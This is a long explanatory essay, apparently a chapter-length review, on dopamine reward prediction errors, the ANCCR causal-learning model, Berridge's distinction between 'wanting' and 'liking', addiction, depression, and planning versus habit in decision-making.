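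Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons. A morsel of apple and a drop of juice produced much the same burst, but puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth produced no such burst. The signal therefore seems to indicate how much better than expected an event was, but not what the event was. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal that learned only from this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain presumably distinguish one reward from another.

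Researchers have since found similar signals in several species, using different recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. People show a counterpart, an electrical brain response to good news that shifts from the feedback to the cue as a person learns, according to *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*.

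There is good evidence that this dopamine signal causes learning and doesn't just resemble a prediction error. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats and used light to stimulate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would otherwise have ignored. In other experiments, briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect on learning as a disappointing outcome.

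### Why a burst doesn't measure a desire

By the fourth trial in the table, the juice produces almost no error, but it is still worth 1. The trained monkeys kept working for juice that no longer produced a burst. A person can still want a fully expected reward just as much, even when her dopamine neurons barely react to it.

Suppose Alice has dinner with an old friend every Friday, and one Friday she finds a ten-pound note on the way there. The note might well produce a larger burst than the dinner, even though she would gladly give up the money to keep the dinner.

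A burst is hard to interpret because it reflects the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A burst of 0.5 could follow a reward worth 1 when the animal expected 0.5, or a reward worth 0.5 when it expected nothing. An experimenter can't work out what the reward was worth without knowing what the animal expected. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reports that the neurons also adjust the size of their response to how widely the possible rewards vary, so a large burst may mean only that the outcome was good compared with the other possible rewards.

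When an animal's predictions are controlled tightly enough, though, its dopamine responses do carry information about what it wants. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, the experimenters used monkeys' choices to measure how much different amounts of juice were worth to them, then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys faced gambles. Each gamble had two equally likely outcomes, such as 0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The better outcome was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, but the responses varied with how much the extra juice was worth to the monkey at that level. The result is impressive, but it took more than 10,000 practice trials per gamble, and nobody could control Alice's expectations about a literary career that tightly.

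Although the burst at a cue grows with the value estimate, it too reflects a difference between the prospects after the cue and those just before it. Someone whose life was steadily full of good things would have few such jumps, but she would hardly lack motivation. *Signals of anticipation of reward and of mean reward rates* makes a similar point about work: if only changes in expectation could motivate people, nobody would bother to act where rewards were plentiful and perfectly predictable.

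Unlike a desire, a value estimate also doesn't specify what is wanted. Alice's desire, for example, is to have published a book. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe such stored estimates as having no content except value. The monkey's 0.94 for the light includes no record that the light is good because of the juice, so even someone who could read the number perfectly couldn't tell from it what the animal wanted.

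A dopamine burst at a cue also doesn't seem to be enough to make an animal start pursuing anything. The neuroscientist Weixing Pan reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can get animals to seek the reward and keep seeking it, but that replacing a cue with the same stimulation does not.

### Looking backwards for causes

In the standard theory, an animal that sees a light predicts what will follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that when something important happens, such as the arrival of a drop of juice, the animal instead learns by searching its memory for what came before. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They call the model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

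The two directions can give very different answers. If a tone comes before every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%. An animal that has stored the backward figure can calculate the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

With ten tones and one reward an hour, that gives 1 × 1/10, or 10%.

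Both theories can account for blocking and many other classic results, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should be largest for the first drops, which are the most surprising, and then decline a little. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slowly discovering that they liked sugar.

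Other tests began with mice that had learned to expect sugar three seconds after a tone. When the experimenters lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon licked later, but the dopamine response to the tone didn't shrink, although discounting implies it should have. When the sugar stopped coming, the response to the tone lasted longer than the licking. In the fuller version of the standard theory, every moment between cue and reward has its own value estimate, so during learning the error should shift gradually from the reward back to the cue. Jeong's group didn't see this shift, though another group had reported it the same year.

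These results are strong evidence against the simplest prediction-error models. It is harder to say whether they refute all such models, because a modeller has to decide which situations the animal distinguishes, and different choices can produce different predictions. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every choice, and complain that this freedom makes the theory unfalsifiable.

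Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) addressed that challenge in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that water followed an odour, A, 75% of the time. One group then began to get extra water without warning between trials. These mice licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Another group got just as much extra water, but it came after a new odour, C. These mice licked in response to A as much as before, and their dopamine response to it fell much less. Yet odour A had come before half of all rewards in both groups, so the backward association was the same.

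A prediction-error model can explain the difference if waiting has value. The worked example set that value at zero. But if water may arrive at any moment, V(waiting) rises, and the error when odour A appears, γV(odour A) − V(waiting), gets smaller. When odour C announces the extra water, waiting without an odour is worth much less, so the error at A stays large. A version of the model that assumed the mice could perfectly time the whole task incorrectly predicted a fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on prediction errors, and the networks developed a suitable way of representing the wait that nobody had built in. This partly answers the objection that modellers can defend the theory by choosing convenient assumptions.

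Two experiments published in early 2026 favour Jeong's side. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone predicted sugar, with gaps of either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Mice with the short gap needed 94 trials on average to learn this, and mice with the long gap needed about 9. Both groups therefore took about the same total time, and nine-tenths of the first group's trials had apparently taught them nothing extra. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials and 4 trials. Giving mice only six trials a day with one-minute gaps didn't speed up their learning, so the explanation isn't that mice with fewer trials were thirstier or had more nights to absorb each lesson. (The rule had limits. With an hour between trials, mice needed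 3.6 trials when it predicted 1.3.)

ANCCR implies such a rule because it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. If rewards are rare, each one has to change the association more. Otherwise, the animal's memory of what precedes rewards would cover a different length of time from its memory of how often rewards and cues occur. A prediction-error model can reproduce this if α grows with the gap between rewards, but it doesn't explain why α should grow.

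In the table, the error at the light is V(light) and the error when no juice comes is −V(light), so the burst and the dip should develop together. Burke and colleagues also tested this prediction, in mice that got sugar after only half the tones. The burst at the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107. Dips are usually smaller than bursts, but that alone wouldn't explain why they began so much later.

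The other experiment concerns forgetting. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. They then played tone A without sugar until the mice stopped licking for it. When tone A led to sugar again, these mice relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. Other mice had the same unrewarded trials with tone A but kept getting sugar after tone B. They relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this, because each reward that arrives without tone A weakens the memory that A comes before rewards. Suppressing dopamine when those rewards arrived protected the memory.

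Some models based on prediction errors can explain this too, if animals infer a hidden change of context and store a separate memory for each context. So the experimenters separated the two stages, playing mice only unrewarded A tones for five days and then only B tones with sugar. If the mice had already stored their memory of A under an old context, the later sugar should not have affected it, but the sugar still slowed their relearning.

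That is strong evidence for backward learning, but Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, which developed ANCCR, led both of the 2026 studies, and other groups will need to repeat them. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with Qian's result. In Qian's experiment, rewards announced by a second odour hardly affected how mice responded to the first, while in Namboodiri's laboratory, rewards announced by a second tone wiped out the memory of the first. The results may differ because the first odour still led to rewards and the first tone no longer did.

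### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

Rats that learn the same fact but behave differently pose another problem for the standard theory. A lever slides into the cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish some distance away. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the food. Some rats run to the lever and sniff and gnaw it. Others go to the dish and wait, and some alternate between the two.

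*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews what dopamine does in the two main groups of rats. Both groups learn the link between lever and food equally well. In rats drawn to the lever, the dopamine burst moves from the food to the lever, as in the monkeys. In rats that go to the dish, it stays at the food throughout training. Drugs that block dopamine prevent rats from learning to approach the lever, but rats can still learn to go to the dish.

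So a rat can learn to expect food without the dopamine signal that, according to the theory, drives such learning. Heck and colleagues think this supports the view that the dopamine burst gives the lever incentive salience, making it attractive in itself. The result might also mean that the food-directed rats rely on a planning system, which works out what the lever leads to and depends less on the dopamine signal.

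Either way, the rats show that dopamine recordings can mislead us about desires. The rat that waits by the dish has no burst at the lever, so an observer might wrongly conclude that only the rat with the burst wanted the food. When the food becomes less appetising or stops coming, the lever-directed rats tend to keep approaching the lever, while the others adjust more readily. The burst seems to be linked to how strongly the lever attracts the rat at least as much as to any interest in eating.

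### If the theory is only partly right

Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is moving towards a new theory that will either greatly improve the prediction-error account or replace it. They note that many dopamine neurons never behaved as textbooks describe, and that some respond when one reward replaces another of about equal value. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward.

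One option is to keep prediction errors but extend them beyond the amount of reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which animals first learned that stimulus A comes before stimulus B, then that B brings a reward. Afterwards, their dopamine neurons responded to A, even though A had never been paired with the reward. The brain must have linked the two associations, which a simple table of stored values could not do.

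Much of the older account would still hold even if its equations turned out not to describe the brain. Expectations affect what animals learn, and changing dopamine activity when a reward arrives changes what they remember, as Steinberg's experiment and the 2026 work on forgetting both found. The algorithm also works whether or not brains use it, since programs have used it to learn backgammon at master level. The claim in most doubt is that an observer can calculate an animal's value estimates from a dopamine response, which a mind-reader would need to do.

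Suppose dopamine surges in Alice's brain whenever her phone buzzes with a reply to one of her comments. According to the prediction-error theory, she has learned that things are going better than she expected. According to ANCCR, the buzz has become an event whose causes are worth learning. If Heck and colleagues are right, the buzz now has a pull like the lever's. The surge would not show, under any of these theories, that she wants to spend her evenings this way more than she wants to write.

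## Wanting something without liking it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine caused pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thought so too, and expected rats to enjoy sugar less once a drug had blocked their dopamine receptors. But the rats seemed to enjoy it as much as before. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson have argued ever since that the brain has one process for pursuing a reward and another for enjoying it, and that dopamine drives only the pursuit. If they are right, Alice could feel strongly drawn to her discussion site every evening yet get little pleasure from it.

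Berridge writes "liking", in quotation marks, for the brain's immediate pleasure reaction to a reward. He writes "wanting" for incentive salience, which makes a cue or an object attractive, so that it grabs attention and draws the animal closer. He uses quotation marks as a reminder that either process can happen without the person noticing. Wanting without quotation marks is a conscious desire for a goal, such as Alice's wish to finish a book. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), "wanting" usually adds urgency to a conscious desire, but the two can occur separately. Learning is also a separate process, since an animal can know what a cue predicts without being drawn to the cue, like the rats that ignored the lever and waited by the food dish.

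### Reading pleasure from a face

Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Experimenters use these reactions to measure "liking" in rats. They put a solution straight into a rat's mouth and count the licks and gapes. The rat doesn't have to seek the food or decide to eat it, so the count doesn't depend on how much the rat wants it.

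The same taste can produce different faces, which suggests that they are more than reflexes for swallowing and spitting. A rat gapes at a sweet drink if it fell ill after drinking it before, and a rat that is short of sodium licks its lips at salt water that would normally disgust it. The reactions therefore depend on both the taste and how good it is for the animal at that moment. They don't prove that the rat consciously feels pleasure. They also work only for tastes, and nobody has a comparable measure of the pleasure of finishing a chapter.

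### Removing and raising dopamine

The strongest early evidence came from experiments in which a toxin destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. They could also still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals could still make them "like" a taste more. They had lost the motivation to get food, but could still enjoy it and learn about it.

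Raising dopamine, by contrast, made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but their facial expressions again showed no change in enjoyment.

"Wanting" depends on a large circuit that includes the dopamine neurons, the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the ventral pallidum, a small structure near the base of the brain through which much of the circuit's output passes. The sites that can increase "liking" are much smaller. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge found a site of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug made rats lick their lips far more at sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made them eat more without "liking" the food more. Another such site is in the ventral pallidum, where damage can make rats gape at sugar. "Wanting" and "liking" therefore share some structures, which makes them hard to tell apart in a brain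 scan.

Human studies fit the same pattern, though they mostly rely on what people report. Drugs or diets that reduce dopamine activity lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward but not how much they like it. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients can become apathetic about rewards, but they still rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normally.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Other patients begin to crave their dopamine medication and visit several neurologists to get more, though they don't necessarily like the medication any more than other patients do. The urges appeared after treatment began, which is good evidence that dopamine can cause urges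 in people.

Brain scans provide weaker support. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, Sambuco and Versace (2026) showed 23 people food photographs in coloured frames. One colour meant that they could have some orange juice. The nucleus accumbens responded most strongly to the photograph, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded most strongly when the juice arrived. We would expect this if different regions were more involved in wanting and in liking. But the accumbens response could equally reflect a prediction of juice, and this kind of scan doesn't measure dopamine.

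### Pulls that people don't notice

In one experiment that Berridge discusses, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any pleasure or change their heart rate, and they said both buttons gave them a placebo. They insisted they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Berridge describes this as "wanting" without a conscious desire for the thing chosen. But the users presumably knew that they wanted cocaine. They didn't know that they favoured one of the buttons, so the experiment shows a mistake about behaviour and its cause more clearly than a mistake about a desire.

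Another study flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and were willing to pay more after happy faces, and did the opposite after angry ones. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. Effects of unseen images can be hard to reproduce, so this result is tentative. If it holds, an influence that people can't report can change how much they want a drink, but only if they already want one.

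### Rats that sought out an electric shock

Rats can also pursue something that hurts them. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber where a metal rod stuck out of one wall and gave a mild shock to any rat that touched it. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so the rats could easily avoid it. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of it, a laser stimulated cells in the central part of the amygdala. In one group, the laser activated only cells with D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor.

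Control rats, whose cells didn't respond to the light, touched the rod a few times on the first day. They then kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat, and soon kept to the other side of the chamber. Over three days they averaged fewer than two shocks a day, while the rats with stimulated D1 cells averaged about 14. Each session ended after 20 minutes or 20 shocks, whichever came first. The stimulated rats stayed close to the rod between shocks, and all of them nibbled, bit or chewed it at least once.

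On the fourth day, the experimenters left the laser off, and these rats took only about two shocks. When the laser came back on the fifth day, they took between 11 and 12. So their attraction to the rod depended almost entirely on what was happening in their brains at the time, rather than on having learned that the rod was good.

The experimenters then hid the rod behind a barrier across the chamber. Rats with stimulated D1 cells climbed over the barrier and touched the rod about ten times a session, with an experimenter lifting them back to the safe side after each shock. Control rats did so once or twice. An observer would normally take such effort as good evidence that an animal valued what it was working for.

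The rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just to get a laser they enjoyed. Nguyen and Berridge let rats earn the laser on its own, by poking their noses into a hole or touching a metal spout. Many did, some hundreds of times, but others wouldn't work for it at all. In the D1 group, the rats that wouldn't work for the laser still took about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for those that would. The rats could have had the laser without any shocks by staying near the rod and not touching it, but none did. When the experimenters replaced the rod with a harmless one that still triggered the laser, stimulated rats touched it no more than controls did.

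The stimulation alone therefore doesn't explain the attraction, and the shocks seem to have added to it. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the stimulation makes an object attractive if something about it, pleasant or mildly painful, already excites the brain's motivational circuits. In an earlier experiment, rats that received similar stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

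Still, the laser may have been part of what attracted some rats. Only four rats in the D1 group with usable results refused to work for the laser. In the barrier test, those four crossed and got a shock about 6 times a session, compared with 12 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but four rats are too few to rule out a real one, and it is large enough that a bigger study should check it.

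The shocks probably still hurt, since the rats often jerked away from the rod even with the laser on, and avoided it almost as soon as the laser stopped. But the experimenters had no direct measure of pleasure like the one for tastes. It is also unclear exactly what the rats wanted. Nguyen and Berridge think it may be more accurate to say that they "wanted" the rod than that they "wanted" the shocks. If so, an animal can be strongly drawn to an object without desiring what it brings.

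### Craving salt for the first time

The rod experiment required a laser, but an ordinary bodily need can also change what attracts an animal. In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who worked with him on addiction) trained rats that had always had enough salt. A small lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon treated the lever as a threat. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) describes one rat pressing itself against the opposite wall.

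The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that make the body respond as if it badly lacked sodium. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted the salt water in this state, so they couldn't have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the learning theory, in which the lever has a stored value that changes only through prediction errors. That value is negative after training and should stay so until the rat tastes salt again and finds it good. A planning system that works out what the lever leads to doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it could predict salt water, but all the rat's memories of that water are bad.

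Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way for bodily state to change the pull of a cue without changing what the animal has learned. They add a number, κ (kappa), for the current state of the body. It is 1 if the state is the same as during training, more than 1 if the animal has a stronger appetite for the reward, and less than 1 if it has had its fill. For a cue with learned value V, the model calculates the cue's pull in one of two ways:

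pull = κ × V, or pull = V + log κ

Suppose the rat has learned a value of −1.3 for the lever, the figure Zhang and colleagues use to simulate a nasty taste.

| State of the body | κ | κ × V | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Some lack of salt | 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Severe lack of salt | 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

Multiplying by κ makes the lever more repulsive as the need for salt grows, which is the opposite of what happened. Adding log κ makes the lever attractive once the need is great enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiplication when a state only strengthens or weakens an existing attraction, as when hunger makes a food cue more appealing, and addition when a state turns an aversion into an attraction or the reverse. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions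 the most attractive, whereas addition preserves their order.

The model describes the change but doesn't fully explain it. Nobody measured κ independently, and the modeller chooses the formula partly based on whether the attraction changed sign. Each appetite also needs its own κ, because a lack of salt should make salt cues attractive without affecting the appeal of sugar cues. The brain must therefore have stored the link between this lever and salt, as well as a value.

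Recordings from the ventral pallidum show this kind of selective change. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats learned that one tone came before very salty water, another before sugar, and a third before nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. When the rats lacked sodium for the first time, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even before the rats had tasted salt again. The neurons' responses to the other two tones didn't increase.

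In a second experiment, rats received two cues in sequence before sugar. The first cue gave the most new information about the sugar, and the second came just before it arrived. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, mainly increased the neurons' response to the second cue, which most strongly drew rats to the sugar dish. It didn't have the same effect on the response to the first cue or to the sugar. The researchers conclude that the drug raised "wanting" without changing prediction or "liking".

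Byrnes, who studies motivation because he hopes to learn how to control the motives of future AI systems built like brains, explains the salt study differently. In his account, the rat has learned that the lever means a salty taste is imminent, and this prediction reaches inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution gave those circuits a rule that a salty taste is good when the body lacks salt. When the rat becomes short of salt, the circuits respond differently to the same prediction, and the rat doesn't adjust any learned value.

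This account may explain why animals sometimes fail to adjust. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty and no longer hungry. The rats favoured the lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Byrnes suggests that the inborn circuits only get predictions about what is about to happen. In the Dead Sea study, salt water followed the lever at once, but a rat that presses for sugar water still has to walk over and open a flap to get it.

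Balleine found some support for this in rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever for food. When they were full, they kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He had eaten watermelon and later been sick from drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off happily to buy more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he got close to the stall.

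Byrnes isn't certain that his explanation of the salt study is right. The rats may once have been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty food, and learned a general rule from it. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't reduce rats' appetite for salt, although switching off the region did. So the salt study is good evidence that a cue's pull can change without new experience of the reward, but weaker evidence that dopamine causes the change.

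### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge first applied their distinction to addiction in 1993. The usual explanation at the time was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. But people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and some drugs are highly addictive without causing severe withdrawal.

Robinson and Berridge's alternative is incentive sensitisation. In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to drugs and to things associated with them, and the change can last for years. It makes a person want the drug more without making the drug more pleasurable. She may therefore feel an intense urge at the sight of a familiar street corner long after she has stopped taking the drug, even though she sincerely wants to stay off it. Not everyone is susceptible, and Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate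 that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to "liking", so addicts may still enjoy their drugs. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. This is useful evidence because it tracks the same people over time, but the study measured wanting by asking them. Their answers may combine the pull of the drug with conscious desires, including a desire to avoid feeling ill.

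Some researchers think addiction is mainly a habit. That fits a smoker who lights up without noticing, but it doesn't fit well with the ingenuity people show when they need money for drugs and their usual dealer has disappeared. Others argue that addicted people have too little dopamine activity, and some brain scans do find fewer dopamine receptors or a weaker response to drugs. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss of receptors, and that a laboratory without drugs may suppress the response. Smokers who work as flight attendants, for example, tend not to crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. That reply is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because a weak response in a scanner then counts against it only if the setting resembles real drug use.

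The theory may also fit some drugs better than others. Some researchers argue that heroin and other opioids don't depend on dopamine the way cocaine does. Robinson and Berridge (2026) defend their theory in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, but accept that the matter is controversial. In their earlier review, they point out that opioids can raise dopamine indirectly, by quieting the cells that normally restrain dopamine neurons.

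### Depression and the loss of anticipation

If "wanting" can grow without "liking", it might also shrink while "liking" stays the same. Many depressed people have anhedonia, which doctors have traditionally defined as a loss of pleasure. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (Schulz, Klaus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether depressed people had lost the pleasure itself or the motivation beforehand. In the study, 52 patients with depression and 51 healthy people rated how much they wanted and liked various snacks, first from pictures, then with the food in front of them and as they tasted it.

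When patients saw only the pictures, they rated their wanting for the snacks about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than the healthy group did, but they rated their liking no lower. Once the food was in front of them, the difference in wanting disappeared, and they enjoyed eating it as much as the healthy group did. Patients who scored higher on a standard anhedonia questionnaire enjoyed the snacks no less than those who scored lower, even though researchers often use that questionnaire to measure capacity for pleasure.

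The evidence for reduced anticipation is weaker than the evidence for normal enjoyment, because the 5-point difference only just reached statistical significance and a second statistical method gave it weak support. The link between anhedonia scores and lower anticipation was firmer. Snacks may also be a poor guide to friendships or work, where depressed people might well feel less pleasure. Because participants rated their own wanting, the study concerns conscious wanting at least as much as incentive salience. Within those limits, the study suggests that some people who seem not to care about something would still enjoy it if they had it.

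### How often the two come apart

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting and reward value normally go together. Hunger makes food more rewarding, so an animal pursues it. When the animal is full, the food is no longer rewarding and the animal stops wanting it.

His evidence comes from feeding monkeys and people until they have had enough. Neurons in a hungry monkey's orbitofrontal cortex respond to the taste or sight of food. After the monkey has drunk its fill of glucose, these neurons stop responding to glucose but still respond to other foods, such as peanuts. The monkey's willingness to reach for each food changes in the same way. People who have eaten plenty of one food no longer rate it as pleasant, but if a different food unexpectedly arrives, they find it pleasant and eat more.

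Rolls accepts that changing dopamine can alter wanting without altering liking. But he thinks most such cases involve artificial interference or illness, and the research largely supports him. The clearest separations of wanting from liking come from toxins, lasers, addictive drugs and Parkinson's medication. Even the salt experiments partly fit his view, because a lack of sodium makes rats both "want" salt and "like" it.

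His evidence doesn't show that wanting and liking are the same process, though. Hunger could act on two separate processes at once, making them rise and fall together as he describes. To find out how often they separate in daily life, researchers would have to track both in healthy people over weeks. The depression study comes closer to this because no drug or laser was used to produce the result, but its patients were not healthy.

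Some evidence suggests that wanting can separate from liking without a drug. Robinson and Berridge report that some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show strong brain responses to gambling or food cues, much as drug users do to drug cues. Uncertainty may contribute, since rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food, even though the first predicts food less reliably. The rewards of a discussion site are also uncertain, because Alice never knows whether the next reply will be interesting.

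If Rolls is right about normal life, a friend should start by assuming that Alice enjoys the site, because people usually enjoy what attracts them, but a strong pull wouldn't prove that she does. He would learn more by asking how she feels after an hour of reading comments than by counting how often she reaches for her phone. He could also see whether she still visits the site with notifications off. Neither the pull nor the pleasure would show that she endorses how she spends her evenings, since she may enjoy every minute and still wish she spent them differently. The weak pull of her desk also doesn't show that she would dislike writing. Like the patients with the snacks, she might want it more once it is in front of her.

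## Whether the brain holds one set of values or several

Alice has just opened her draft when her phone buzzes. She picks it up without thinking, partly because doing so has often been rewarding and partly because sudden noises draw attention. If asked, she would say that finishing the page matters more. One influential theory explains such conflicts by dividing the brain into several systems that value actions in different ways. If it is right, anyone trying to infer Alice's values from her brain would have to choose which system to examine or find where the brain combines their results.

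### Planning, habit and inborn responses

The planning system values each action by working out its likely consequences, using what a person knows about which actions lead to which outcomes and how good those outcomes would be for her now. It calculates these values afresh, so they change as soon as she learns something relevant. The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation, since three possible actions at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences to consider.

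The habit system keeps a running estimate of how well an action has turned out, based on the rewards that followed it and corrected by prediction errors. This produces a tendency to repeat what has worked. The system is quick, but its estimate includes no record of why the action was worth taking.

The inborn response system responds to a reward, a threat or a cue that predicts one with a preset reaction, such as approaching food or freezing near a predator. An animal can learn new cues for these reactions, as Pavlov's dogs did, but it doesn't learn the reactions themselves. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, point out that these evolved responses save an animal from having to learn what to do, but can help or harm it depending on the circumstances. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger demonstrated the harm by putting chicks in a runway where a food cup moved away if they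 walked towards it and came closer if they walked away, and the chicks kept chasing the food.

Experimenters use a devaluation test to tell planning from habit in animals. They teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the lever but withhold the pellets, because a rat that tasted one after pressing might learn that pressing now turns out badly, and a habit system can learn that too. A rat that presses less must therefore have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A rat that keeps pressing seems to be acting out of habit.

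Christopher Adams found in 1982 that rats cut back after moderate training but not after long training, as expected if habits take time to form. The same shift is harder to produce in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

Persistence doesn't prove that a behaviour is a habit, though. Dickinson's thirsty rats didn't favour the lever for sugar water until they had drunk some while thirsty. Before then, they may have been planning with an outdated idea of how good the drink would be.

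### A task that separates planning from habit in people

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play about 200 rounds of a game for money. In each round, players first picked one of two Tibetan characters that meant nothing to them. One character led to a screen of one colour 70% of the time and a screen of another colour 30% of the time, and the other character did the reverse. On that screen, players chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

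The rounds with an unusual screen are the informative ones. Suppose character 1 usually leads to green and character 2 to blue, and a player thinks that the best option on either screen pays out 40% of the time. Both characters are then worth 0.4. She picks character 1, lands on blue against the odds, wins, and raises her estimate for blue to 0.6. A planner would now calculate:

character 1 = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

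character 2 = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

So planning pushes her towards character 2, the better route to blue, while habit pushes her towards character 1, because she won after picking it.

| Last round | Habit alone favours | Planning alone favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same character | Same character |
| Usual screen, no win | Other character | Other character |
| Unusual screen, win | Same character | Other character |
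| Unusual screen, no win | Other character | Same character |

The players' choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the usual screen had appeared, as planning predicts. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 players, the sign of planning in 10, and both in seven.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which players choose by a weighted average:

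value = w × planning value + (1 − w) × habit value

The median weight on planning was 0.39, which leaves 0.61 for habit. If the player's habit values are now 0.6 for character 1 and 0.4 for character 2, a planning weight of 0.39 gives totals of about 0.55 and 0.45, and she will probably choose character 1 again. A planning weight of 0.8 gives 0.49 and 0.51, which makes her slightly more likely to choose character 2.

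The researchers also scanned the players and found that the prediction-error signal in the lower striatum reflected planning as well as habit. The standard theory assigns this signal to the habit system, so it should not have depended on which screen was the usual one. The mix of planning and habit in the signal roughly matched the mix that best explained the players' choices, and the signal reflected more planning in people who planned more. This is a problem for anyone who wants to study the two systems separately.

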